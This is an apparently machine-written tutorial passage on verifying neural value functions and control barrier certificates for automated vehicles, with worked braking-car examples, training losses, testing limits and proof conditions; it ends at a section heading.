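# Formal verification of learned value functions and barrier certificates for autonomous driving

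## What a safety certificate is: value functions, barrier functions and safe sets

Formal verification of learned safety certificates draws on control engineering and machine learning. It aims to prove mathematically that an automated vehicle, under a stated model of how it moves, can always avoid a given kind of failure, such as a collision. The proof concerns a safety certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every situation the vehicle may be in. If the number is zero or less, the vehicle can avoid the failure for as long as it runs, provided it acts suitably from then on. A positive number gives no such assurance.

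Engineers use two families of these functions: value functions, which come from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, and barrier functions. A computer can calculate them almost exactly for simple vehicle models, but for richer models researchers train neural networks to approximate them. A trained network can be wrong at states that nobody tested, which is why proof is needed. A car braking towards an obstacle is the easiest example of what the functions should do, and it doesn't need a network.

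### Safe now, and able to stay safe

The state x of a vehicle is the list of numbers that describe it and its surroundings at one moment. A control input u is something the vehicle can set directly, such as braking or steering, and a policy π is a rule that picks an input for each state. The dynamics model x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) gives the next state from the current state and input. Many models add a disturbance input for whatever the designer cannot predict. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods that keep robots safe while they run, lists wind, motor wear and modelling error as disturbances. A robust guarantee must hold for every disturbance within fixed bounds. Every state the vehicle visits must satisfy the safety constraint h(x) ≤ 0.

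In this example, a car drives straight at a stationary obstacle. Its state is (v, d), where v is its speed and d is the remaining gap. Its only input is a deceleration u between 0 and a = 8 m/s², the deceleration of a hard stop on a dry road. The gap must not be negative, so h = −d.

At 20 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle, the car still meets the constraint, but no input that the model allows can prevent a crash. Stopping from 20 m/s takes v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m, so even under full braking the car reaches the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already unsafe because it is flying too fast to turn away.

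We need to distinguish the states that meet the constraint now from the states from which the vehicle can keep meeting it. Safety certificates are about the second set, and a proof about the first is nearly worthless for driving. Papers use the term "safe set" for both. Hsu and colleagues use it for the second set. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, use it for the first, and use "control-invariant subset" for the states from which some input always keeps the vehicle inside.

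### The value function

Under full braking the car's speed after t seconds is v − at and its gap is d − vt + ½at², until it stands still at t = v/a. The gap is smallest at that moment, when it equals d − v²/(2a). The worst value that the constraint function −d will ever reach is therefore

V(v, d) = v²/(2a) − d.

This is the value function of the braking car, measured in metres. At 20 m/s and a gap of 30 m, V = 25 − 30 = −5, so the car stops with five metres to spare. At the same speed and a gap of 20 m, V = 25 − 20 = +5, so the car needs five more metres to stop than it has.

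*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines V^π(x), for any policy π, as the maximum of h(x_t) over all future time steps t when the system starts at x and follows π. The paper counts zero or less as safe, as do the formulas below. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign, with the inequalities reversed.

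The optimal value function is the smallest V^π(x) that any policy can achieve. For a car that can only brake, full braking is the best policy, so the formula above is already optimal. It is no longer optimal if the model includes steering, because a car at 20 m/s and 20 m might be able to swerve into a free lane. In that case, +5 is the value of the braking policy but not the optimal value. Whether a state is unsafe therefore depends on which inputs the model contains.

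When there are disturbances, the optimal value is the outcome of a game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, defines the game between a controller that steers away from failure and a disturbance that steers towards it. The disturbance can react instantly to the controller. This assumption makes the analysis cover the worst possible disturbance, although real disturbances such as wind do not react to the driver.

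How does one find V when no formula is at hand? The definition implies a recursion: the worst value from now on is either the present value or the worst value from the next state on,

V^π(x) = max{ h(x), V^π(next state under π) }.

In continuous time, the recursion for the optimal value becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name. Without disturbances, and wherever the worst moment still lies ahead, it implies that the best available input keeps V constant. For the braking car, V changes at the rate V̇ = v(1 − u/a), which is zero under full braking (u = a) and positive under any softer braking. One second of full braking takes the car from 20 m/s and 30 m to 12 m/s and 14 m, where V is again 144/16 − 14 = −5. Solving the equation therefore also gives a controller, which chooses the input that minimizes V̇.

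### Why one step is enough

A set of states is forward invariant under a policy if a system that starts in the set stays in it. The set is controlled invariant if some policy makes it forward invariant. Suppose every state in a set S meets the constraint, and the policy leads from every state in S to a next state that is also in S. Then a system that starts in S is still in S after one step and, by induction, after every later step, so it always meets the constraint.

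This short argument carries the whole subject. A claim about unlimited time, which no simulation can exhaust, has become a claim about single steps. Yang and colleagues use the two properties as the conditions that their verification program checks, and they show that the region where V^π ≤ 0 always has both. The price is in the word "every". A million simulated stops test a million states, while the induction fails if one state in S leads out of it. (A second price, which Hsu and colleagues point out, is that a model in discrete steps is silent about the time between them, so that a careful designer must cover the gaps separately.)

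### Barrier functions

The induction works for any function, not just the worst future value V, as long as the region where the function is zero or less has the two properties. This is the idea behind barrier functions, which have to satisfy inequalities, whereas the value function has to solve an equation.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo, who in the 1940s gave the condition for a set to be invariant under smooth motion. If B is zero or negative on the safe side, the condition is that wherever B = 0, the rate of change Ḃ must not be positive and the gradient of B must not vanish. A system on the edge of the region then never moves outwards. In the 2000s, researchers who wanted to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches arrived at much the same condition and called their functions barrier certificates.

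A barrier function in this sense belongs to a system whose policy is fixed. A control barrier function demands less, only that at each state some allowed input exists which satisfies the inequality. The same line runs through *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025): barrier functions certify forward invariance, and control barrier functions certify control invariance. The modern version of the inequality, which Ames and colleagues present, applies inside the region as well as on its edge:

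for each state there is an allowed u with Ḃ ≤ −γB, where γ > 0.

A more general increasing function can replace the factor γ. Deep inside the region, B is strongly negative, so it may rise quickly. Near the edge, B may rise only slowly, and at the edge it must not rise at all.

The constraint itself, B = −d, does not work as a barrier for the braking car, because its rate of change is v, and the brake does not appear in it. If the car is still moving at d = 0, no input helps. A workable barrier has to take account of speed. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use one that amounts to B = τv − d, which requires a gap of at least τ seconds of travel. They meant it for following another vehicle, but it can also be applied to the stationary obstacle, where full braking gives Ḃ = v − 8τ. With τ = 2.5 s, Ḃ is never positive at speeds up to 20 m/s, so B is a valid barrier function for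 that range. With τ = 1 s, Ḃ is positive above 8 m/s, so B is not valid for that range. At 20 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle, it gives B = 0 and so marks as safe the state from which the car is bound to crash.

The valid version is too cautious instead. At 20 m/s it requires a gap of 50 m, although the car needs only 25 m. If a state lies in the region of any valid barrier, some policy keeps the constraint satisfied from there forever, so the optimal value at that state is zero or less. The optimal value function therefore gives the largest safe set that exists, and a barrier function usually gives a smaller set within it.

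The size of a safe set matters in practice, since small ones are easy to find. For example, all collision-free positions at standstill form a safe set, because a vehicle that never moves stays in it. Hsu and colleagues recall early automated cars that abandoned merges into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

The two families also overlap. Ames and colleagues describe how to build a barrier from an evasive manoeuvre, such as a swerve or rapid braking, by taking the worst constraint value along it. Under mild conditions, the result is a control barrier function. It is also, up to sign, the value function of the manoeuvre, and the braking car's V is an example.

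### Safety filters

A certificate is usually used in a safety filter, which monitors the normal controller's commands and changes any that would take the system out of the certified region. The normal controller can be anything, including a neural network, because the proof does not depend on it. Hsu and colleagues prove that the largest safe set allows a "perfect" filter, one that overrides an action only if it could take the system out of that set immediately. A filter based on a smaller set is still safe, but it intervenes earlier than necessary.

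The switching form is simpler. The filter computes the next state under the proposed command. If V is zero or less at that state, the filter allows the command. Otherwise it switches to a backup policy, which for the car is full braking. If the filter acts every 0.1 s and the normal controller holds a speed of 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m per step. The filter then allows the command as long as the gap is at least 27 m, and below that it brakes at 8 m/s².

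The minimally invasive form searches the allowed inputs that satisfy the barrier inequality for the one closest to the proposed input. When the inequality is linear in the input, as it is for a wide class of vehicle models, this search is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. With V as the barrier and γ = 1 per second, the inequality for the car is v(1 − u/8) ≤ −V. At 20 m/s, the inequality gives the following results.

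| Gap (m) | V (m) | Least deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | −20 | 0 |
| 30 | −5 | 6 |
| 26 | −1 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 0 | 8 |

The same certificate now produces braking that starts earlier and builds up. A larger γ delays it.

Ames and colleagues add that if the inequality also holds in a zone outside the region, a vehicle that noise has pushed out will be drawn back in. The braking car has no such zone because its V̇ is never negative, so it cannot recover lost braking distance.

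A filter can also work without a stored certificate by simulating the backup policy at each step. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such designs. All three require the simulated backup to meet the constraint throughout and end in a known invariant set within a fixed time. Standstill is such a set for the car, so a few seconds of simulation are enough to show that the backup meets the constraint indefinitely. Model predictive shielding tests a single plan, which follows the normal controller for one control interval and then switches to the backup. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and commits to the latest one that meets the requirements. The backup control barrier function method uses the simulated manoeuvre only to define the safe set, and computes its input with a quadratic program.

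Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the normal controller alone wherever model predictive shielding does, and possibly elsewhere. For example, if stopping on the rails of a level crossing counts as a violation, a filter that only checks whether the car could brake safely one interval from now will never let it cross. A filter that checks braking four seconds from now may show that the car would stop safely on the far side. Kim and colleagues see a general source of excess caution in the way these filters assess the normal controller by whether an emergency stop would work, even when driving on is safe.

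### The cost of exact computation

The formula for the braking car came from school physics, but most models have no such formula. The standard method for these is to lay a grid over the state space and solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at every grid point. With 100 points per axis, a model with two state variables needs 10⁴ grid points, and one with six needs 10¹². Six is a reasonable number of variables for a car that steers beside another car. At four bytes per point, storing one copy of the six-variable function takes 4 terabytes.

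*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit of grid-based reachability at about five dimensions. Hardware has since improved the speed far more than the limit. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per axis in 16 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the safe set while the robot moves. But 31 points across a 100 m gap are more than 3 m apart, and at 51 points per axis the solution takes 0.22 seconds, too long for the control rate they wanted. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that above four dimensions the appropriate tools are still learned approximations or methods that split the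 problem into smaller ones. Splitting can be very effective, and Bansal and colleagues report results for a quadrotor model with ten state variables, but it is exact only when the dynamics separate in the right way.

A neural network can be trained on sampled states, without a grid, and its size does not have to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. But training does not guarantee that the two properties the induction relies on hold at every state.

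## How neural networks learn certificates, and why their errors are hard to see

The ordinary way to train a network is to give it inputs together with the correct outputs. For value functions this is rarely possible, because a designer who had the correct values would not need the network. Training relies instead on the recursion from the previous section. If f_π(x) is the state that follows x under a fixed policy π, the true value function satisfies

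V(x) = max{ h(x), V(f_π(x)) }

at every state. Yang and colleagues call this a self-consistency condition. An untrained network V_θ, where θ stands for its weights, breaks the condition almost everywhere, and anyone who has the dynamics model can compute by how much. Training adjusts the weights until the two sides nearly agree.

### Solving the equation by iteration

One way to compute V is to start with a guess, compute the right-hand side at every state, and use the result as the next guess. This works if the first guess is h, because after k rounds the guess equals the worst constraint value over the next k steps.

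From other starting points, the iteration can settle on a wrong value. Suppose the braking car has stopped 5 m from the obstacle. Its next state is the same, so the equation becomes V = max{−5, V}, and every number from −5 upwards satisfies it. If the first guess there is +3, it stays at +3 in every round, and every moving state from which the car would brake to that spot ends up with at least +3. A function that equals 1,000 everywhere also satisfies the equation. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses constants of this kind to show that the iteration is not a contraction mapping. A contraction mapping brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor in each round, so it has exactly one solution and reaches it from any start.

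These false solutions are harmless. If a function W satisfies the equation exactly, W(x) is at least as large as both h(x) and W at the next state, so it is at least as large as every later constraint value. The region where W ≤ 0 is then a safe set, though it may be empty. The danger comes from functions that satisfy the equation only approximately, as every trained network does. If V_θ at each step is 10 cm too low relative to its value at the next, the error adds up to 2.5 m over the 25 steps of a 2.5-second stop.

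### The discount and its price

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the iteration converge by mixing in the present constraint value:

V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max{ h(x), V(f_π(x)) }.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the γ in the barrier inequality. With the discount, the only solution for the standing car is −5. If γ = 0.9, a wrong guess of +3 becomes 2.2 after one round and 1.48 after two, and the error keeps shrinking by a tenth each round. Akametalu and colleagues had introduced a slightly different discount a year earlier. They also sketched how to use it in reinforcement learning, in which a program can learn from observed transitions without equations of motion, but left the idea for future work. Fisac and colleagues carried out the idea with their own discount and learned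 safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than grids can handle.

A network can't store a separate number for every state, so the iteration becomes a minimisation. Yang and colleagues draw N random states x_i from the whole state space and reduce the mean squared error between the two sides:

(1/N) Σ ( V_θ(x_i) − [ (1 − γ) h(x_i) + γ max{ h(x_i), V_θ(f_π(x_i)) } ] )².

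Their networks have two hidden layers of 32 units. Training takes 100,000 rounds with 256 states each, or about 25 million sampled states.

The discount has a price, and it falls on the wrong side. Since h never exceeds the true value, mixing it in can only lower the result, so the discounted function marks too many states as safe. The braking car shows how much this matters. Under full braking, its discounted value is an average of all future constraint values, in which each step of 0.1 s counts γ times as much as the one before. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, but the discounted function accepts less:

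| Discount factor γ | Gap accepted as safe at 20 m/s (m) | Greatest magnification of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 22.9 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 24.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 (no discount) | 25.0 | no limit |

The last column shows why one doesn't simply choose a γ very close to 1. For a contraction, the distance between a guess and the solution is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest discrepancy between the two sides of the equation. A γ near 1 therefore gives the right boundary in theory and a weak hold on the network's errors in practice. The usual compromise is to raise γ during training. (Yang and colleagues kept it at 0.9 in this phase, since they repair the network afterwards.)

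One can also keep the discount and require a safety margin. Akametalu and colleagues derive one for their version from the longest time that can pass before the worst moment, but it can be large. For the car, with γ = 0.99, constraint values capped at 100 m and a worst moment at most 2.5 s away, the margin is 22 m, almost the whole braking distance.

### Learned reachability in 2026

The discount introduced in 2019 is still standard. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) builds its driving method on it, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the discount is used because the equation is not a contraction without it. But *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving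 Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different equation that is a contraction and is meant to keep the zero boundary in the correct place. The results of its numerical experiments agree closely with conventional solutions.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the shift in another way. Its function is positive if the system reaches a known safe base set without a violation on the way, and zero otherwise. Discounting reduces the value of a late arrival but never to zero, so in theory the boundary doesn't move. A network, however, only approximates this function. If the car comes to rest after 25 steps, a discount of 0.9 per step leaves a value of about 0.07, and an approximation error of that size is enough to make a safe state indistinguishable from an unsafe one.

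The most informative measurements come from *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested learned value functions on a humanoid robot. The researchers trained a walking policy, disturbed the robot, and recorded the states from which it later fell or was hit by a ball. With the discounted equation of 2019, the learned function had marked 49 to 60 per cent of these states as safe in three simulated tasks, and 45 and 72 per cent in two tasks on the real robot.

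Chen and colleagues attribute the missed failures to updating one step at a time. If a fall lies 25 steps ahead, its effect has to pass back through 25 updates, each of which relies on the network's own unreliable estimate of the next state's value. Their method instead draws a random number of steps n, takes the worst constraint value observed over those steps, and uses the network's estimate for the state after them only with a probability that falls as n grows. This cut the share of missed failures to between 0.2 and 6.5 per cent in simulation, and to 20 and 31 per cent on the real robot. A network trained on the worst values of complete recorded trajectories did little better on the real robot, at 20 and 23 per cent, so most of the remaining errors there probably came from the difference between simulation and reality. Chen and colleagues were testing their own method, and on a walking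 robot, so the percentages don't transfer to cars, though the direction of the error probably does. They prove that the exact solution of their new equation also never exceeds the true value, so it too leans towards calling states safe.

### DeepReach: training on the differential equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, started from the continuous-time equation instead. Their value function V(x, t) is the worst constraint value between time t and a fixed end time T, when the controller does its best and the disturbance its worst. In the sign convention used here it satisfies

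max{ ∂V/∂t + min_u max_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), h(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = h(x).

Here f gives the rate of change of the state, and d is the disturbance. At every state and time, one of the two terms is zero. Either the worst moment lies ahead and V stays constant under best play, or the worst moment is now and V equals h. When a network replaces V, the left-hand side is generally not zero, and its value is called the residual. DeepReach samples random states and times and minimises the size of the residual plus the error in the end condition.

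No discount is necessary, because the end condition rules out the false constant solutions. Training first fits the network at time T, where the right answer is h, and then works backwards. The drawback is that the result covers only a limited time. In the main benchmark T was one second, and a one-second value function for the braking car would not cover a stop that takes 2.5 seconds.

The loss contains the slopes of V, which affects the choice of network. A ReLU network, built from the function max(0, z), is linear on each of many pieces of the state space, so its slope jumps from piece to piece. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead. The ReLU version and the other alternatives they tried had about ten times the mean squared error. However, Yang and colleagues' verification method requires piecewise linear functions, so it can't be used on the more accurate sine networks.

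The benchmark was a pursuit between two vehicles with three state variables, one of the few such problems with a nearly exact solution. After 16 hours of training, DeepReach had a mean squared error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and put 0.43 per cent of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Bansal and Tomlin regard this as a sign of high quality. It is a good approximation, but it cannot serve as a certificate because the induction in the previous section allows no exceptions.

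Bansal and Tomlin also trained a ten-variable function for a driving problem, which took 25 hours. A car has to pass a stranded vehicle by moving into the oncoming lane while another car approaches. In the simulations they show, the controller derived from the network made both cars swerve in time. They had no exact solution to compare the function with, and they assumed the oncoming driver would cooperate. They acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees hard to give.

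### Neural barrier functions

A barrier function only has to satisfy inequalities, so its training loss has one term for each of them. In its simplest form, for a fixed policy, the loss is the sum of

- the mean of max{0, −B(x)} over sampled states that violate the constraint, which penalises the network for including them;
- the mean of max{0, B(f_π(x))} over sampled states inside the region, which penalises steps that lead out of it;
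- a small multiple of the mean of B(x) over all sampled states, which enlarges the region.

For a control barrier function, the second term uses the best allowed input instead of the policy's input. Without the third term, B could be +1 everywhere, a useless solution that satisfies the first two terms because the region is empty and no state in it can break a condition.

Yang and colleagues encountered this problem when they used similar terms to repair networks at known violations. Their invariance term is the value at the next state minus the value at the current one. Training can reduce that difference while both values rise, which pushes states out of the region, and in some experiments the region disappeared. Earlier work countered the shrinkage by lowering the output at random states, as in the third term above, but this can pull in states from which a crash is unavoidable. Yang and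 colleagues lower the output only at states outside the region that meet the constraint and step into the region, both with a small margin.

Whatever the exact form of the loss, its terms conflict. Training places the boundary where they balance, and the inequalities need not hold exactly there. Chen and colleagues also note that barrier training usually enforces the inequalities only at sampled states, so the guarantee has to come from a separate verification.

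### What the weights do not show

A learned certificate's errors are hard to see even though nothing in the network is hidden. For a system with two state variables, the network of Yang and colleagues has 1,185 weights and biases, and anyone can use them to compute its value at any given state. But the true boundary can't be worked out from them alone, because whether −0.3 is a wrong answer at some state depends on where the dynamics lead from there, possibly many steps later. The learned boundary also has no compact formula to inspect. With 64 ReLU units, the network may have up to 2⁶⁴ linear pieces, and the boundary consists of segments from the pieces it crosses. One can plot this boundary when the system has two state variables, but not when it has six.

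Apart from the discount, the errors have three sources. One is the network's limited capacity. The value function of the braking car contains the curve v²/16, which a network made of linear pieces can only approximate. A straight line joining the curve's points at 16 and 20 m/s is off by 25 cm at 18 m/s.

Training also uses only a finite sample of states, and nothing holds the network to the equation between them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that training on new samples can undo what the network learned from earlier ones.

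The third source is that the loss averages errors over states. Suppose the two sides of the equation differ by 5 m on one millionth of the state space and agree everywhere else. This adds 25 × 10⁻⁶ m² to the mean squared error, as much as a harmless discrepancy of 5 mm everywhere. A loss curve that has flattened near zero is compatible with either.

Value functions are especially sensitive to these errors. The true value stays constant under full braking, which leaves no margin for error. Wherever the network's error is even slightly larger at the next state than at the present one, some state near the boundary counts as inside while its successor counts as outside, and forward invariance fails. A cautious barrier tolerates larger errors. The function 2.5v − d from the previous section drops by about 1 m in a tenth of a second when the car brakes fully from 10 m/s, so errors of less than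 half a metre cannot break the condition there.

Yang and colleagues give an example of this in a trained network. Their simplest task, the double integrator, is similar to the braking car. The controller sets the acceleration of an object on a line and has to keep it between two position limits. The true safe set is known, and no valid safe set can be larger. After the training described above, the learned region was larger, and states near its boundary left it in a single step. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to the combination of approximation error and the discount, and they could remove these failures only by training further on the violations.

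This was a toy problem, but the same thing happened with a network that He and colleagues had trained in 2024 without verification, and that had already worked as a safety filter on a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues picked a starting state from which the robot goes on to violate the obstacle constraint. The network gave this state a negative value, meaning safe, but the value rose above zero as the robot moved towards the obstacle.

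### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Can't one simply test the network at a great many states? Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, define the violation set as all states where V_θ ≤ 0 although the constraint fails there or the next state has a positive value. The certificate is valid only if this set is empty. Suppose it fills one millionth of the state space. A random state then misses it with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, and a million independent, uniformly drawn states all miss it with probability

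(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

If violations fill a millionth of the space, a flawed certificate passes a million random tests more than a third of the time. Three million tests would reduce this to 5 per cent. But if the violations fill only a billionth of the space, the certificate still passes three million tests 99.7 per cent of the time.

Plenty of ordinary driving could pass through a region that fills only a millionth of the state space. With six state variables, a block that covers a tenth of each variable's range fills 0.1⁶, or one millionth, of the space. If speed runs from 0 to 40 m/s and the gap from 0 to 100 m, the block spans 4 m/s of speed and 10 m of gap, along with a tenth of the range of each of the other four variables.

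Vehicles also do not visit states uniformly. A safety filter overrides the normal controller only when the car is near the boundary of the certified region, which is where violations of forward invariance are found. A thousand cars, each checking its certificate ten times a second, go through a million states in 100 seconds, and in dense traffic many of those states may be near the boundary.

A directed search does better than random sampling because it can follow the slope of the network towards states where a condition is about to fail. But Clement and colleagues point out that such a search explores only the neighbourhood of its current position, so it may report no violation while unsafe states remain elsewhere. Random tests can support a statistical bound on how much of the space violates the conditions, but the induction is valid only if every state in the region satisfies them, and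 checking this requires reasoning about whole regions of states at once.

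## The conditions that a proof must establish

To certify a learned function V for a vehicle that follows a fixed backup policy π, a verifier has to prove two statements about every state x:

- **Constraint satisfaction:** if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- **Forward invariance:** if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f_π(x)) ≤ 0.

Yang and colleagues call a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) > 0 a constraint counterexample. An invariance counterexample is a state from which the vehicle leaves the region in one step.

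The true value function meets both conditions, but a function with very different values can meet them too, because they restrict only the signs of V. Yang and colleagues chose these weaker conditions because approximation errors make it almost impossible for a network to satisfy the value function's equation exactly.

The weaker target is enough for a safety filter with any normal controller. Clement and colleagues prove this by considering the two things the filter can do. If it allows a command, it has just checked that the next state is in the region. If it overrides the command, the backup policy acts, and forward invariance puts the next state in the region. (Both cases assume that the vehicle moves as the verified model predicts.)

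An empty region, which barrier training has to guard against, still satisfies the conditions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) rules it out with a third condition, which requires the region to contain a given set of starting states.

### A one-neuron candidate

Suppose that training for the braking car, at speeds up to 20 m/s, has produced

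V̂(v, d) = N(v) − d, with N(v) = 0.625v + 1.25·max(0, v − 10).

This network has a single ReLU neuron, which becomes active at 10 m/s. N equals the true stopping distance, v²/16, at 0, 10 and 20 m/s and is linear between these points. The stopping distance curves upwards, so the line segments lie on or above it. Every state with V̂ ≤ 0 is therefore safe, because a car that brakes fully from there stops in time.

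At 8 m/s and a gap of 5 m, V̂ = 5 − 5 = 0, so the state is just inside the region. In 0.1 s of full braking, the car slows to 7.2 m/s and travels 0.76 m, which leaves a gap of 4.24 m. V̂ is now 4.5 − 4.24 = +0.26, so the car has left the region. This is a counterexample to invariance, even though the car stops a metre short of the obstacle.

The example also shows that the two conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a set of states from which the policy always satisfies the constraint, although Yang and colleagues state that they are both. The candidate's region is such a set, but it fails the conditions because it is not forward invariant. The conditions are necessary for the largest such set, but not for every smaller set inside it. A verifier can therefore reject a region from which the car would never crash, and an engineer cannot tell from the counterexample alone whether the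 car was in danger.

With time steps of 0.1 s, the candidate fails on its boundary at speeds between 5.4 and 10.4 m/s and above 15.4 m/s, which together make up nearly half of the speed range. But the strip of failing states is at most 46 cm deep, so if gaps run up to 100 m, only about one in 900 randomly drawn states falls in it.

### The repair and its price

Under full braking, N(v) falls at a rate of 8N′(v), where N′ is the slope of N, while the gap shrinks at a rate of v. V̂ does not rise as long as the fall in N at least matches the loss of gap:

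N′(v) ≥ v/8.

The candidate's slope of 0.625 is enough up to 5 m/s, but the network uses it up to 10 m/s. Its slope of 1.875 is enough up to 15 m/s, but the network uses it up to 20 m/s. (A step of 0.1 s gives a little more room, which is why the failures begin at 5.4 and 15.4 m/s.)

Each straight piece has to be steep enough for the highest speed on it. This requires a slope of 10/8 = 1.25 on the lower piece and 20/8 = 2.5 on the upper one, so the repaired function is

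N(v) = 1.25v + 1.25·max(0, v − 10).

V̂ satisfies both conditions. If V̂ ≤ 0, the gap is at least N(v), which is never negative, and V̂ cannot rise under full braking. But at 20 m/s, V̂ requires a gap of 37.5 m, although the car needs only 25 m.

More pieces reduce this excess. If n equal pieces cover the range up to 20 m/s, each is 20/n m/s wide, and piece number k needs a slope of 2.5k/n. Adding up the rises gives

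N(20) = (20/n) · (2.5/n) · (1 + 2 + … + n) = 25(n + 1)/n metres.

| Straight pieces | ReLU neurons | Gap demanded at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 99 | 25.25 |

With a single piece, the barrier is the cautious 2.5v − d from the first section. Equally spaced kinks already give the smallest required distance at 20 m/s that this slope condition allows.

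A candidate's slopes are harder to get right than its values. A ten-piece version of the original candidate, which again joins points on the true curve, is at most 7 cm too cautious, but it still fails because one braking step from its boundary at 20 m/s raises V̂ by 6 cm. The ten-piece function that passes requires 2.5 m more than necessary at that speed. Adding neurons makes the certificate less cautious but gives the verifier more cases to check, since a step may begin on one piece and end on another.

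*ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2026) reduces caution by combining several certificates for the same closed-loop system. A system that starts in one invariant set stays in that set, so the union of invariant sets is also invariant. For the braking car, a second two-piece function with its kink at 5 m/s requires a gap of 3.1 m at that speed, compared with 6.25 m for the repaired function. At 20 m/s, the second function requires 40.6 m, compared with 37.5 m for the repaired function. The union requires only the smaller of the two gaps at each speed.

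Any such proof gives meaning only to the sign of V̂. At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the repaired function gives −2.5, although the car would stop with 15 m to spare. The proof also covers "every state" only within a bounded range. At 36 m/s (about 130 km/h), the repaired function requires a gap of 77.5 m, but the car needs 81 m to stop. A filter that relies on this certificate must therefore also keep the speed at or below 20 m/s.

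### One fixed policy, or some allowed input

The conditions so far concern a single policy. For a control barrier function, the second condition becomes the inequality from the first section, which requires that at every x with B(x) ≤ 0, some allowed u gives Ḃ ≤ −γB. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the full statement to be proved, which also requires B to be positive wherever the constraint fails.

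A verifier can refute a certificate for a fixed policy with one calculation at one state. If the certificate only claims that some allowed input works at each state, the verifier must find a state at which every allowed input fails. Samanipour and Poonawala describe this condition correctly in words, but their printed formula uses the worst allowed input where other papers use the best, so it requires every input to work. Read literally, it would require the car to be safe even if it coasted from the last point at which it could brake in time.

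In the usual vehicle models, Ḃ is linear in the input, so the best input lies at a corner of the allowed set, as Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. Only the corners then need to be checked. For the braking car, these are no braking and full braking. Separate limits on steering and braking give four corners, and the best one can change from state to state. In discrete time, checking the corners is generally not enough, because V at the next state is generally not linear in the input and the best input may lie between the extremes.

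A proof must show that the condition holds within the car's input limits. For the braking car, B = N(v) − d changes at the rate v − N′(v)u, so on the boundary of the region the car needs a deceleration of at least v/N′(v) to keep B from increasing. At 8 m/s the original candidate requires 8/0.625 = 12.8 m/s², and just below 10 m/s it requires almost 16 m/s². If the verifier ignored the braking limit of 8 m/s², the failed candidate would pass as a control barrier function, because a car with unlimited brakes could reach these decelerations.

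If a proof can use any input, a poor controller cannot cause a good certificate to be rejected. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) trained a barrier network with 32 neurons for a drone that has to avoid a tree trunk. They had a solver check the network under the drone's normal controller, and the solver rejected it because, at one state near the boundary, the controller made the barrier value rise at a rate of 1.30. With zero input, the value at that state would have fallen slightly. Their own method, which looks for any suitable input, accepted the certificate.

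The braking car has the same problem if its backup policy brakes at only 4 m/s². The slope condition then becomes N′(v) ≥ v/4, which the repaired function does not satisfy, although harder braking would keep the car in the region.

A proof for a fixed policy comes with a controller that is ready to use, whereas a proof that a suitable input exists leaves the vehicle to find that input while driving. The theorem that Wang and colleagues rely on also requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the input changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. Showing that a suitable input exists at each state does not guarantee such a controller, and with ReLU networks the lack of this guarantee can make a certificate wrong.

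### Boundaries with kinks

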